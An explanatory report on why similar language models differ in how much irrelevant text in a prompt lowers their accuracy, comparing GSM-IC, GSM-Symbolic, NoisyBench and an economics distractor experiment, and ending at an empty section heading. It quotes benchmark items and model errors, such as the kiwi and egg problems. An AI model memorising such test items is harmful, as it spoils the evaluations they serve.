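# Why similar frontier AI models differ so much in their sensitivity to irrelevant information

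## What counts as irrelevant information and how its effect is measured

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of writing to produce text. A user describes a task in a prompt, and the model writes an answer. Prompts often contain more than the task needs, such as search results, an earlier conversation, or a stray detail in the same paragraph. This extra material can change the model's answer even when it has no bearing on the correct one. The size of the effect varies a good deal between models, including models that score almost the same on ordinary tests.

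A distractor is text added to a task that leaves the correct answer unchanged and that a competent solver does not need. *Wrong and More Confident* (Akimitsu, 2026), an experiment with graduate economics problems, sets the same conditions for a "red herring" and also requires that the passage look relevant.

In a well-known school problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four, and sells the rest at the market for $2 each. How much does she earn a day? *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (Qu and Gomes, 2026) uses this problem to separate the steps of a solution. The solver works out which operations the story calls for, puts in the numbers, and calculates (16 - 3 - 4) x 2 = 18 dollars. If the problem also said that Janet gives 15% off to anyone who buys 50 eggs or more, the answer would still be $18, because she has only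 nine eggs to sell and no customer can qualify. A model that applies the discount anyway gets $15.30. The added sentence is based on a bulk discount on anchors in *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), which repeats an earlier test of this kind on newer models.

A sentence saying that Janet drops two eggs on the way to market is not a distractor, because it changes the answer to $14. A remark that nine eggs go to market is harder to classify. It is unnecessary and doesn't change the answer, but it gives the solver half the solution. Test builders therefore screen for accidental help. Lee, Jo and colleagues removed 2.7% of their material this way in *Lost in the Noise* (2026), and *The First Drop of Ink* (2026) describes using a small language model to discard any distractor that contained the answer in any wording.

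### GSM8K and GSM-IC

Janet's problem comes from GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 grade-school word problems that Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI released with *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). People wrote the problems, which take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. About 7,500 are for training and 1,000 for testing. Cobbe's group thought a bright middle school student should be able to solve them all, but the models of 2021 mostly could not. One with 6 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training) solved 20.6% after training on such problems, and only 5.2% when it had to answer without writing out the steps.

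As in most exams, the facts in these problems are usually there because the solver needs them. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, set out to see what happens when that stops being true. Their test, GSM-IC, starts from 100 GSM8K problems and puts one irrelevant sentence into each, just before the question. Templates supplied the sentences, and three features varied independently:

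- whether the sentence kept to the problem's topic
- whether it mentioned someone connected with a character in the problem, such as "Jeanne's neighbor"
- whether its number was of similar size to the numbers already there

The combinations came to 58,052 examples, of which the researchers used a sample of 4,000.

These results are dated, since the models are from 2022. OpenAI's code-davinci-002, with one worked example in its prompt, solved 95.0% of the original problems and 72.4% of the altered ones. It solved 63.1% when the added sentence was on the problem's topic and 80.7% when it was off topic. Shi and colleagues also used a stricter count, in which a problem counted as solved only if the model solved it no matter which sentence was inserted. By that count, the model solved 6 of the 100 problems. In one problem, Maria buys an $8 bar of soap every two months, which comes to $48 a year,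 and the added sentence says that her neighbor buys shampoo every ten months. When prompted to break the problem into parts, the model applied the ten months to Maria's soap and answered $960.

Telling the model to feel free to ignore irrelevant information raised accuracy from 72.4% to 77.8%, and the share of problems solved under every variant from 6% to 15%. Telling it only that it was about to solve grade-school math problems made no significant difference. Sampling 20 solutions and taking the most common answer helped more, raising accuracy to 88.1%. The model evidently had some ability to ignore the irrelevant sentence but often failed to use it. The original drop in accuracy may overstate the effect of that sentence, because Shi and colleagues kept only problems that at least one of their prompting methods had already solved. This raises the score on the problems without the added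 sentence, and some of the drop may come from lucky successes that any change of wording would have undone.

This test is now largely too easy for frontier models. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) used the GSM-IC sentences most likely to mislead, those with overlapping characters, similar numbers and the same topic, and still classed them as easy distractors in problems that models typically solve with little or no extended reasoning. The closest measurement from 2026, *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (March), used new clauses of the same kind. It tested Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and the older GPT-4o on 117 questions whose added clause had passed a check for true irrelevance. Accuracy fell by zero to two percentage points, and none of the drops was statistically significant. One plainly irrelevant sentence in a children's arithmetic problem therefore no longer distinguishes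 strong models from one another, but harder tasks still can. On Akimitsu's economics problems, an added passage of about 37 words lowered the scores of 38 models by an average of 12.3 points.

### Kinds of distractor

Neutral filler adds length but gives the solver nothing to act on. For example, *Reasoning Shift* (Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev, 2026) puts long passages from Shakespeare's plays before mathematics and science questions. A no-op clause, such as the one about Janet's bulk discount, is much shorter, usually contains a number, and is placed inside a mathematics word problem.

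Qu and Gomes compared the two on the same problems, using Llama-3.3-70B, a model from the end of 2024 and so a historical case. When it wrote out its steps, the model solved 95.0% of the clean problems. Its accuracy was 94.1% with digit-free filler added, 89.8% with filler that matched the no-op clause in length and used the same number in a harmless description, and 78.0% with the no-op clause itself. Extra length explains very little of the drop to 78.0%. The stray number accounts for some of it, and wording that suggests a calculation accounts for most of the rest.

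Random documents and chat histories resemble the irrelevant text in ordinary use, such as when a search tool returns the wrong page or a user changes the subject. Lee and colleagues built NoisyBench from eleven existing datasets covering document-based questions, reasoning, alignment and tool use. They ran each dataset with nothing added, then with an unrelated document, then with an unrelated conversation between a user and a chatbot.

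Their last condition used hard negatives, which are distractors written to closely resemble the question or its evidence. Lee and colleagues had a language model write these from the benchmark questions. In tests with long documents, a hard negative can be an entire report on the right subject that lacks the answer. *MUDDLE* (2026), a test of document understanding, adds two or four such documents to the source and compares the result with adding the same number of random ones. All the added documents are 10 to 40 pages long, so any gap should be due to resemblance rather than length.

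Irrelevant material that resembles the target problem lowers accuracy in some tasks but not others. In *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models*, Gupta, Liu and Zou (2026) surrounded a target problem with other problems and varied how closely these resembled it. Closer resemblance lowered accuracy in arithmetic, where the surrounding problems shared the target's topic but needed a different operation, and lowered it more in analogy puzzles, where every surrounding problem suggested a competing rule. It had no such effect in questions about a chain of events, because the names in the question already identified the right chain.

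A second task embedded in the prompt fits the definition less well. The model does not need the extra text to answer the first task, but it cannot ignore that text, because the prompt asks for both answers. Rodionov and colleagues gave models two independent problems in one message. Gupta and colleagues tested smaller added tasks on five open models from 2024 and 2025. Remembering a three-word sequence barely changed average accuracy in arithmetic (88.3% without the added task, 88.5% with it), but counting keywords lowered it to 82.2%. Such a drop combines the effect of distraction with the effect of doing more work, so it is best treated separately from the effect of text that the model could ignore.

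### The paired design and the two drop measures

To measure the effect of a distractor, researchers give a model the same task twice, once with the distractor and once without. The question, correct answer, instructions and model settings stay fixed, so the difficulty of the task cancels out. Akimitsu's experiment applied this design to 60 problems, each written with and without a red herring, and with and without a request for an explanation. Every model answered all four versions of each problem five times, which gave 45,402 scored responses.

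Clean accuracy is the share of tasks that a model answers correctly with no distractor present. Write C for clean accuracy and D for accuracy with the distractor, both in percent. Then:

accuracy drop = C - D, in percentage points

relative drop = (C - D) / C

The relative drop is the accuracy drop as a share of C, the model's accuracy without irrelevant information. Shi and colleagues instead reported the share that remained, D / C, as "normalized accuracy". For code-davinci-002, this was 72.4 / 95.0, or 76.2%, so the accuracy drop was 22.6 points and the relative drop was 23.8%.

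The two measures can rank two models differently by sensitivity. NoisyBench shows this for two reasoning models from 2025 tested with hard negatives. The scores are harmonic means over the eleven datasets, an average that low scores pull down strongly.

| Model | Clean | With hard negatives | Accuracy drop | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 77.8 | 48.0 | 29.8 points | 38% |
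| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 58.4 | 32.7 | 25.7 points | 44% |

Gemini lost more percentage points, while Qwen lost a larger share of its clean accuracy. Both rankings are valid. The accuracy drop measures how many more errors to expect per hundred tasks, but it favors weak models, which have less accuracy to lose. In Akimitsu's data, about a fifth of the model-problem pairs never produced a correct answer even on the clean version, so no distractor could lower their accuracy. Excluding those pairs raised the estimated drop from 12.6 to 17.1 points. The relative drop partly corrects for this, but it can exaggerate small changes when clean accuracy is low. A model that falls from 4% to 2% has lost half its accuracy, though the change may be only a handful of questions. When two models have the same clean accuracy, both measures rank them the same way.

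Both are also net figures. Suppose a model solves 90 of 100 clean tasks, and the distractor turns 12 right answers wrong and 2 wrong answers right. Accuracy drops by 10 points, though 14 answers changed. Some of those changes would have happened without the distractor, because many models do not give the same answer every time. A sound measurement therefore needs repeated runs and a reasonable number of tasks. Akimitsu's average drop of 12.3 points has a standard error of 2.7.

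### How developers train these models

Training begins with pretraining. The model predicts each next token in enormous amounts of text, and an algorithm adjusts its parameters to make the actual next token more probable. Most of a model's general knowledge and command of language comes from this stage.

Supervised fine-tuning is further training in which the model imitates example answers. It can use the same objective as pretraining but with different material. Cobbe and colleagues, for example, fine-tuned their models this way on worked solutions to school math problems. What the examples include or leave out can affect how the model treats an irrelevant sentence.

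In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a scoring rule grades them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. An outcome reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct, not on how the model reached it.

Reasoning models are language models trained to write a chain of intermediate steps before the answer, now often with extensive reinforcement learning. The pieces of text in that chain are called reasoning tokens, and reasoning length is the number of them. Rodionov and colleagues counted an average of 28,771 reasoning tokens per problem for Qwen3.5-27B on a set of olympiad mathematics problems. Reasoning length can also grow during training. The 7-billion-parameter reasoning version of Olmo 3, an open model, averaged 2,671 reasoning tokens on an easier set of problems after supervised fine-tuning and 3,664 in its final form. A reasoning budget is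 a limit on the number of reasoning tokens, which a user may request in the prompt or a developer may enforce in software.

### What "otherwise similar" means

In this report, "otherwise similar" models have close clean accuracy on the task, came out at about the same time and had a similar type of training. Comparing a strong new model with a weak old one reveals little about distractors, because the two differ in nearly everything. When clean accuracy is close, the two drop measures agree. Release dates matter because methods change within months. Type of training is a rough category, since most companies disclose little about their data, but it separates reasoning models from the rest. Settings also matter, because 16 of the 38 models in Akimitsu's experiment could produce reasoning tokens but did not do so by default.

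Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 4 31B are suitable to compare because both are 2026 reasoning models of roughly the same size, and they scored 74.5% and 72.7% on the clean olympiad problems. When Rodionov and colleagues put a second problem in the same message, Qwen lost 12.1 points and Gemma lost 19.9. When they put Shakespeare in front of the problem instead, Qwen lost more than Gemma, 6.7 points compared with 5.7.

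## How far current models differ

The best measurement of the range of differences across the models people use comes from Akimitsu's economics experiment, which gave the same problems to 38 models. A comparison of two models, such as Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 4 31B, cannot show that range.

### Thirty-eight models on sixty economics problems

The problems cover graduate microeconomics, including consumer choice, monopoly, bargaining and externalities. Each has one verified answer and a worked solution. A typical problem is 226 words long. The solver must first decide what kind of situation it describes, for example whether a spending limit actually restricts the buyer's choice. Akimitsu expected economics to be a sharp test because an irrelevant passage can lead a model to misjudge the situation before it does any arithmetic.

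Each problem had four versions, with or without the irrelevant passage and with or without a request for an explanation. This 2 x 2 design is "within-subject", meaning that each model and each problem serves as its own control. Each model answered each version five times, in separate calls, so no answer could affect another.

Of the 45,600 planned answers, 198 broke off early or failed for technical reasons. A fixed rule graded the simplest answers, and Grok 4.3, which was not one of the 38 models, graded the rest. Gemini 3.1 Pro regraded a sample and agreed with Grok on 97.6% of those answers.

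The 38 models included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro, along with older ones such as Gemini 2.0 Flash. None of the studies in this section tested a model released since September 2026. Distractor results for those newer models may exist, possibly in their system cards (the documents that developers publish about a model's abilities and risks), but the research for this report did not include a search for them.

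Even the clean problems were hard, with average accuracy of 58.7% and a range from 27.4% for the weakest model to 83.4% for the best. Adding the passage lowered average accuracy by 12.3 points, a relative drop of 21%. Asking for an explanation raised accuracy by about six points but did not reduce the drop. The passage lowered accuracy by 11.6 points without the request and 13.1 points with it, a difference that was not statistically significant.

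Thirty-seven of the 38 models did worse with the passage. The exception, Claude Sonnet 4 (2025), gained 0.2 points. The largest drop was 27.3 points, but Akimitsu does not name that model in the text. Results for single models appear in charts rather than tables, so the text does not include a named pair with similar clean accuracy and different drops. Among the strongest models, the drop ranged from 2 to 23 points.

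Clean accuracy did not predict the drop (the correlation was 0.00), and Akimitsu concludes that the passage harms the strongest models about as much as the weakest. That is true in percentage points, but a 12-point drop takes away 15% of the best model's correct answers and 45% of the weakest model's. Stronger models had more correct answers to lose and did not lose more of them, which suggests that they are somewhat more resistant. The relationship is loose, though, so it is compatible with the 21-point range among the strongest models.

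Other broad categories also explain little of the spread. Models that reason by default lost about as much as the others. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, lost about 3.7 points more than closed ones, but that difference was just short of statistically significant and depended on how Akimitsu classified a single model.

Some of the spread must be noise. The study's design allows a rough estimate of how much, without the per-model tables that Akimitsu released separately. Each model gave about 600 answers with the passage and 600 without. If each answer were a coin toss, the standard error of a model's drop would be 2.9 points, and noise would typically spread 38 equally sensitive models over about 12 points. The actual range was 27.5 points, so the models do differ in sensitivity on these 60 problems.

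A different set of problems might put the models in a different order. Suppose a model loses 12 points because its answers to one problem in eight change from reliably right to reliably wrong. If the 60 problems are a sample of all the problems that Akimitsu might have written, the standard error of that drop is about 4 points. An error of that size could spread the measured drops of 38 equally sensitive models over as much as 18 points. The models at the two ends of the range probably still differ in sensitivity, but a five-point gap between two models in the middle is very weak evidence that they do.

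A harder set of problems could also make the same model look less sensitive, because accuracy cannot fall on problems that the model never solves even without the passage. In separate calls, Akimitsu asked each model to rate the difficulty of the clean problems from 1 to 10. The passage lowered accuracy by 17.6 points on the problems rated easiest and by only 6.1 on those rated hardest. Akimitsu takes this as a sign that the damage is worst where models are most confident. But part of the difference comes from the problems that a model never solved without the passage, which made up 42% of those rated hardest and 14% of those rated easiest. After Akimitsu set aside the problems that a model solved less than half the time, the average drop rose to 21.4 points and no longer varied significantly with the rating.

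### Models with the same clean score

For named models with close clean accuracy, the better source is NoisyBench, which Lee and colleagues published in January 2026. Its seven models are all reasoning models from 2025, so the results describe the generation before the current one. Its eleven datasets fall into four groups:

- questions about documents (SealQA, MultihopRAG and MuSiQue)
- reasoning (the general puzzles of BBEH-Mini, the competition mathematics of AIME25 and the graduate science questions of GPQA-Diamond)
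- alignment (two sets on whether a model expresses self-awareness or a wish to survive, and BBQ, which tests for social stereotypes)
- tool use (customer service for a shop and an airline, from a test called TauBench)

Each condition has 2,766 examples. The random documents come from an existing test of long-document reading, and the random conversations come from WildChat, a collection of real exchanges between users and chatbots.

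NoisyBench's overall averages hide most of what is interesting, partly because of the way Lee and colleagues calculate them. The results on single datasets are more useful. MultihopRAG asks questions that require evidence from several news articles. The four larger models scored as follows, in percent:

| Model | Clean | Random document | Random chat | Hard negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 84.0 | 81.0 | 82.8 | 33.0 |
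| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 77.0 | 74.0 | 71.0 | 31.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 77.0 | 74.0 | 71.3 | 72.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 70.0 | 41.0 | 65.3 | 63.3 |

Gemini-2.5-Flash and gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, have the same clean accuracy, the same accuracy with a random document, and nearly the same accuracy with a random conversation. But with a hard negative, Flash loses 46 points and gpt-oss loses fewer than five. Even if the dataset had only 100 questions, each score would have a standard error of about four or five points, so noise cannot explain the 41-point gap.

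DeepSeek-R1-0528 lost 29 points when given a random document unrelated to the question, but only 6.7 when given a hard negative. This is the reverse of what we would expect if documents that resemble the question were more distracting. DeepSeek also lost about 28 points with random documents on both customer service tasks, which makes a fault in a single test a less likely explanation. On the shop task, Gemini-2.5-Flash started three points higher than DeepSeek and lost only 3.4.

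Gemini-2.5-Pro and gpt-oss-120b also scored almost the same on the clean survival questions, at 84.4% and 84.7%. Adding a random document lowered Gemini's score by 5 points, to 79.3%, and gpt-oss's by 35 points, to 49.5%, although gpt-oss had held up well against hard negatives on MultihopRAG.

On BBQ, five of the seven models had clean scores of 93% or 94%. With hard negatives, they scored from 74.4% (gpt-oss-120b) down to 33.7% (DeepSeek-R1-0528). Random documents had a much smaller effect on DeepSeek, which scored 87.0%, and on Gemini-2.5-Pro, which scored 90.0%. Lee and colleagues cite DeepSeek's 33.7% and Gemini's 60.5% as evidence that random text alone can make a model misaligned, but their table lists both figures under hard negatives. The survival questions support their claim better, at least for gpt-oss.

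### One trait or several

If sensitivity to irrelevant information were a single trait, a model that resisted distractors in one test would tend to resist them in others, and the order of the models would stay roughly the same. NoisyBench allows a direct check. These are the accuracy drops, in percentage points, that hard negatives caused on five of its datasets:

| Model | SealQA | MultihopRAG | MuSiQue | GPQA-Diamond | BBQ |
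|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 1.6 | 51.0 | 49.9 | 14.6 | 33.5 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 5.2 | 46.0 | 36.5 | 10.8 | 26.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 22.8 | 4.6 | 20.7 | 5.0 | 18.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 19.0 | 6.7 | 12.8 | 5.3 | 59.3 |

The models' ranking by accuracy lost changes from one dataset to the next. DeepSeek lost the least on MuSiQue and by far the most on BBQ. The two Gemini models lost around half their accuracy or more on MultihopRAG and almost nothing on SealQA, while gpt-oss and DeepSeek showed the opposite pattern. Both datasets test questions about documents, and Lee and colleagues produced the hard negatives for both by the same method, so even "sensitive to hard negatives in document questions" is too broad a description of these models. Over all eleven datasets, Gemini-2.5-Pro lost more points than DeepSeek on seven and fewer on four. Their averages fell by similar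 shares, 38% and 34%, so the averages don't show how much the two models differ on individual datasets.

MultihopRAG and MuSiQue, which both require combining facts from several passages, divide the models in much the same way. Models from the same developer also resemble one another. Pro and Flash differ in clean accuracy on most datasets, but their drops rise and fall together from one dataset to the next. The two Qwen3 models in NoisyBench both lose far more on MultihopRAG (47 and 37 points) and MuSiQue (54 and 53) than on GPQA-Diamond (6 and 11). A developer's models usually share data and training methods, so this resemblance is what one would expect if training influences where a model loses the most accuracy, but it does not show which part of training is responsible.

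Sensitivity is therefore best described as several partly related weaknesses. A model can have one without the others, so calling it "robust to distractors" means little unless the task and the kind of distractor are specified. All seven models lost accuracy on average under every noisy condition, so they may also share a general weakness, but they differ mostly in the more specific ones.

### Tests that vary one thing at a time

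The datasets in NoisyBench differ in many ways, including subject, length and answer format. Two other studies from 2026 used simpler material, which makes it easier to see what changed.

In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026) tested 16 open models on chains of if-then rules. Each chain takes four steps (if A then B, if B then C, and so on), with random strings in place of the letters. The model is told that the first item is true and must say whether the last one is. They mixed in 1 to 128 rules about unrelated items, doubling the number each time, and ran 20 trials at each level. Every model received the same prompts. They stopped testing most models once accuracy fell below 95%.

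Most models had little trouble with up to 32 irrelevant rules. At 128, Qwen3.5-9B, gpt-oss-20b and Microsoft's phi4-reasoning:plus still answered every trial correctly, while three small models fell to 80% accuracy. deepseek-r1:14b dropped the most, answering 13 of 20 trials correctly with 64 irrelevant rules. Like phi4-reasoning:plus, it is a reasoning model from the first half of 2025 with about 14 billion parameters.

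In another part of the study, DeepSeek had to follow chains in which every rule was necessary, and it stayed at 95% or better even with 64 rules. Length therefore does not explain why it often failed when it had to pick four relevant rules out of 68.

With only 20 trials per level, the smaller differences are uncertain. A model with 16 correct answers may be no worse than one with 20, although a gap between 13 and 20 is harder to dismiss. The correct answer was also always "True", so a model that answered "True" to everything would get a perfect score. This makes a perfect score weaker evidence than a drop. The concern applies to the seven models in the study that were tuned to follow instructions and not to reason at length. When Islam and colleagues gave these models contradictory rules, for which the expected answer was "Indeterminate", the models usually answered "True" and almost never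 "Indeterminate". The perfect score of gpt-oss-20b is more convincing because the model recognized the contradiction in 72.5% of trials.

The other study, *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026), altered 100 GSM8K problems in seven ways, each at up to five levels of severity. Two of the alterations are distractors. One inserts irrelevant sentences on the problem's topic, and the other pads the problem with background that isn't needed to solve it. A model "collapses" when its accuracy falls below 80% of its own accuracy on the unaltered problems.

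Golsefid tested four older models: OpenAI's o4-mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Microsoft's phi4-mini, all from 2025, and OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini, a historical case from 2024. Only gpt-4o-mini collapsed under the distractors. Irrelevant sentences made it collapse at the mildest level, and padding did so at the third. Its accuracy was 89.3% on clean problems, and across all levels it averaged 68.3% with irrelevant sentences and 64.8% with padding. These averages give more weight to the more heavily altered problems.

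Distractors did not lower the score of phi4-mini, the weakest of the four models. It solved 72.3% of the clean problems, 72.9% with irrelevant sentences and 77.6% with padding. Typos lowered its score to 47.2%, while gpt-4o-mini, which had a serious weakness to distractors, still scored 85.3%. All four models' scores collapsed when Golsefid added conflicting instructions or made the question impossible to answer, but these changes are not distractors because a model cannot simply ignore them.

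Gemini-2.5-Flash appears in both these results and NoisyBench's. On Golsefid's school problems, irrelevant sentences barely changed its accuracy (94.3% without them, 94.7% with them). On MultihopRAG, hard negatives cut its correct answers by more than half. A simple test can reveal a particular weakness in a model, but passing one is little evidence of how the model will handle a long document that looks like the right source.

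### When the model works as an agent

The software around a model can also change how much irrelevant text affects it. An agent is a model that works in a loop, choosing a tool, reading the result and deciding what to do next. Lee and colleagues built agents from their reasoning models using smolagents, an open software library, and gave them tools such as a document search and a calculator. On clean tasks, the agents did better than the same models working alone, but they did worse with random documents, random conversations or hard negatives.

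Lee and colleagues suggest several reasons for the reversal. Agents tend to treat whatever a tool returns as reliable. They can also treat a wrong idea from an early step as established in later steps. Irrelevant text can also lead an agent to search for the wrong thing, which brings in more irrelevant text. These explanations are plausible, but the comparison shows only that the reversal happens, not which of them cause it.

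The reversal matters for anyone choosing between systems by their scores on clean tests. Search tools often return unhelpful pages, and when they do, the version with the higher clean score may be less accurate.

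## How much of the difference comes from the tests

A measured accuracy drop depends on the test as well as the model. For example, if it is unclear whether the added sentence is relevant, the test may mark a reasonable answer wrong. Such flaws can make two equally sensitive models look different or hide a real difference. Ambiguity is the most serious flaw, and it is easiest to see in the best-known test of no-op clauses.

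### GSM-Symbolic

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, most of them at Apple, tested 25 models in *GSM-Symbolic* (2024). All the models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results are out of date, though people still cite them as evidence about current models. The researchers turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates by replacing the names and numbers with blanks and setting rules for what could fill them. They filled each template 50 times, producing 5,000 problems that need the same steps as the originals but that no model could have memorized.

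GSM-Symbolic also tests models on math problems with an added statement that looks relevant but doesn't change the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185. In another, Liam buys school supplies that now cost $291 in total, with the added detail that prices were 10% lower last year. OpenAI's o1-preview took 10% off and answered $261.90.

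All 25 models did worse with the added clause. GPT-4o fell from 94.9% to 63.1%, and o1-preview, the most resistant of the strong models, fell from 92.7% to 77.4%. The paper's widely quoted "up to 65%" comes from Microsoft's small Phi-3-mini and appears to be a drop in percentage points from that model's score on the original GSM8K problems. The fairer baseline is its score on the same templates without the clause. By that measure, Phi-3-mini fell from 80.7% to 18.0%, a drop of 62.7 percentage points, or 78% in relative terms.

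Worked examples did not fix the problem. Mirzadeh and colleagues put eight solved versions of the same question, without the irrelevant clause, in front of the altered one. The scores of the main models they tried barely changed, although some weaker models improved a good deal. Eight solved problems that each contained an irrelevant clause did not help either.

Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that these models match a problem to similar ones from training and copy the steps, rather than reasoning logically. On this view, a model subtracts the small kiwis because similar phrases in its training problems usually called for subtraction. They noticed that models often multiplied when a problem mentioned a "discount", whatever the context.

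### Whether the added clauses were really irrelevant

A rerun in March 2026 challenged that conclusion. Mirzadeh's group had not released the no-op problems, so the rerun used new clauses that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote with the published examples as a guide. Across the 945 usable problems, accuracy fell by almost as much as in the original study. GPT-5.5 then sorted the clauses into truly irrelevant, ambiguous and relevant, and classified only 117 as truly irrelevant. On the problems with those clauses, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost at most two percentage points, too little to distinguish from zero.

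The result for GPT-4o is the most informative, because the rerun used the version that was current when the original paper came out. The choice of problems, rather than progress in AI, must therefore explain why a drop of about 30 points nearly disappeared.

There are still reasons to doubt that ambiguity fully explains the drops. Claude Opus 4.6 also sorted the clauses and kept 36% of them, while GPT-5.5 kept 12%. The two models agreed only weakly, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.32, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But most of the disagreement may be because GPT-5.5 was stricter. If the kappa measures agreement on whether to keep or remove each clause, Opus would have kept about 100 of the 117 clauses that GPT-5.5 kept. The drops were also indistinguishable from zero on the larger set that Opus kept.

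A more serious concern is that the filter may have kept only the easy distractors. It removed a clause saying that the same bags held 8 kilograms last season, because a reader might take this as an alternative weight. It kept a clause saying that Luis took three unpaid days off in February, in a problem that asks for a later total. Both clauses describe past events that the question does not ask about, and a careful solver would ignore them. Liam's old prices resemble the clause about the bags, and his problem says explicitly that the prices given are current.

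The auditor, GPT-5.5, was also a language model, so an irrelevant but misleading clause may mislead it too. If it then labels the clause ambiguous, the audit removes exactly the kind of clause that causes other models to fail. The researchers point out that the models failed on the clauses labeled ambiguous and not on the others. This could happen because the clauses were ambiguous, but also because the same clauses misled all the models, including the auditor.

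Finally, with only 117 problems, a true drop of about four points could easily go undetected, though one of 30 points could not. The rerun therefore suggests that unclear clauses caused much of the original drop, but it does not show how much, because nobody outside the original group has been able to sort the original clauses.

### What a reasonable reader would do

The paper on the rerun also argues that people usually mention a fact for a reason. If a problem says that 4 of the 20 apricots on a tree are unusually small, a reader may assume the writer wants them left out, since there seems to be no other reason to mention them. School problems strengthen this expectation because they rarely contain a number that isn't needed. *Word problems*, a review of what makes such problems difficult, reports that extra information makes pupils less accurate because they believe they should use every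 number.

The argument is stronger for some clauses than for others. A remark that three of a player's baskets were later found to be worth two points instead of three could well change the total. But the size of Oliver's kiwis doesn't affect the answer, because the question asks how many he has.

People often make this kind of mistake in experiments. Lawson, Larrick and Soll (2022), in *When and why people perform mindless math*, gave one short problem each to 1,794 adults. One problem asked how much Joey spent when he bought a pack of chips at a store where water costs $3, chips cost $1 and gum costs $2. The answer is $1, but 23% of those asked added all three prices and answered $6. In another, Billy has 28 pens and gives away nine pencils, and 27% of those asked subtracted the pencils from the pens. Across the experiment, 21% of the answers came from a needless calculation.

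The assumption that every price matters doesn't fully explain why people add the prices, because the difficulty of the addition also affects how many people do it. When Lawson and colleagues changed the prices to $1.05, $0.75 and $1.70, the share of people who added them rose from 23% to 37%. In a second experiment, 602 people picked the prices themselves from a menu, so they had less reason to think that the experimenter had chosen the numbers for a purpose. Again, more people added the prices when the numbers were awkward (68%) than when they were round (53%). Lawson and colleagues think that an available calculation distracts people from working out what the problem requires.

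An irrelevant number doesn't always have this effect. In *The Demands of Simple and Complex Arithmetic Word Problems*, Hickendorff (2021) gave 444 Dutch pupils in grades 3 to 6 problems with and without an irrelevant number. In one problem, 684 contestants "from 10 different countries" start a cycling race and 248 drop out. Pupils in every grade did equally well on both kinds. Unlike the prices and the pencils, the number of countries doesn't suggest a calculation. Qu and Gomes found the same contrast in Llama-3.3-70B.

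These results make a no-op failure weaker evidence that a model can't reason, since many adults who can reason make the same mistake. It is still a mistake, because Joey spent $1. To find out how many of the no-op problems are ambiguous, researchers would need to give people both versions of the same problems, which neither the original study nor the rerun did.

Ambiguity also affects comparisons between models. Suppose two models notice that a clause could be read either way, but one tends to use everything in the prompt and the other tends to take the question literally. The test will count only the first as sensitive to distractors, even though the models differ in how they interpret the writer, not in whether they can recognize irrelevant information. Some of the gap between GPT-4o and o1-preview in 2024 could have come from this.

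The same doubt applies to newer tests. Akimitsu keeps the 60 economics problems private so that they do not end up in training data, but shares them with researchers on request. An outside audit like the one in the rerun would make the average drop of 12.3 points easier to interpret.

### How averaging changes the gap

NoisyBench combines its eleven datasets with a harmonic mean, which is the number of scores divided by the sum of their reciprocals. Scores of 80 and 20 have an arithmetic mean of 50 but a harmonic mean of 32, because the low score contributes four times as much to that sum. A model that does very badly on one dataset therefore gets a low average, however well it does on the rest.

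The choice of mean matters most for the comparison between gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-R1-0528. Their clean averages are almost equal under either method. With a random document added, Lee and colleagues report relative drops of 15.1% for gpt-oss and 25.3% for DeepSeek, using the harmonic mean. Recalculating from their table with the arithmetic mean gives 13.0% and 15.2%, which reduces the gap from about ten percentage points to about two. Much of the original gap comes from the airline customer service task, where DeepSeek's score fell from 53.5% to 26.0%. That task accounts for 22% of the points DeepSeek lost but 38% of the change in the sum of reciprocals used to calculate its harmonic mean.

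The table shows the relative drops for the four larger models under both methods.

| Model | Random document, harmonic | Random document, arithmetic | Hard negative, harmonic | Hard negative, arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 9.0% | 7.5% | 38.3% | 28.9% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 7.6% | 8.2% | 35.4% | 26.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 15.1% | 13.0% | 30.3% | 20.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 25.3% | 15.2% | 34.2% | 24.7% |

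With hard negatives, using the arithmetic mean makes every drop about ten percentage points smaller but barely changes the order of the models or the distances between them. The method of averaging can therefore create a gap between models in one condition while having almost no effect on the gaps in another.

The highest figure in NoisyBench depends on it even more. The "up to 80%" in the paper's summary is the 80.6% relative drop of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small model, under hard negatives. On the shop's customer service task, that model scored 10.2% without distractors and 0.8% with them. Without this dataset, the relative drop is 51% instead of 81%. With all eleven datasets included, using the arithmetic mean gives a drop of 45%.

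Scoring rules can have a similar effect. The two customer service datasets use pass^k, which counts a task as solved only if the model succeeds in all of k attempts. The other datasets use pass@k, which requires only one success. If a distractor lowered a model's chance of success on a single attempt from 90% to 80%, pass^k with four attempts would fall from 66% to 41%, while pass@k would stay above 99%. Unless k is 1, accuracy drops on the two kinds of dataset are not comparable, and the stricter rule produces the low scores that dominate a harmonic mean.

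### Ceilings and floors

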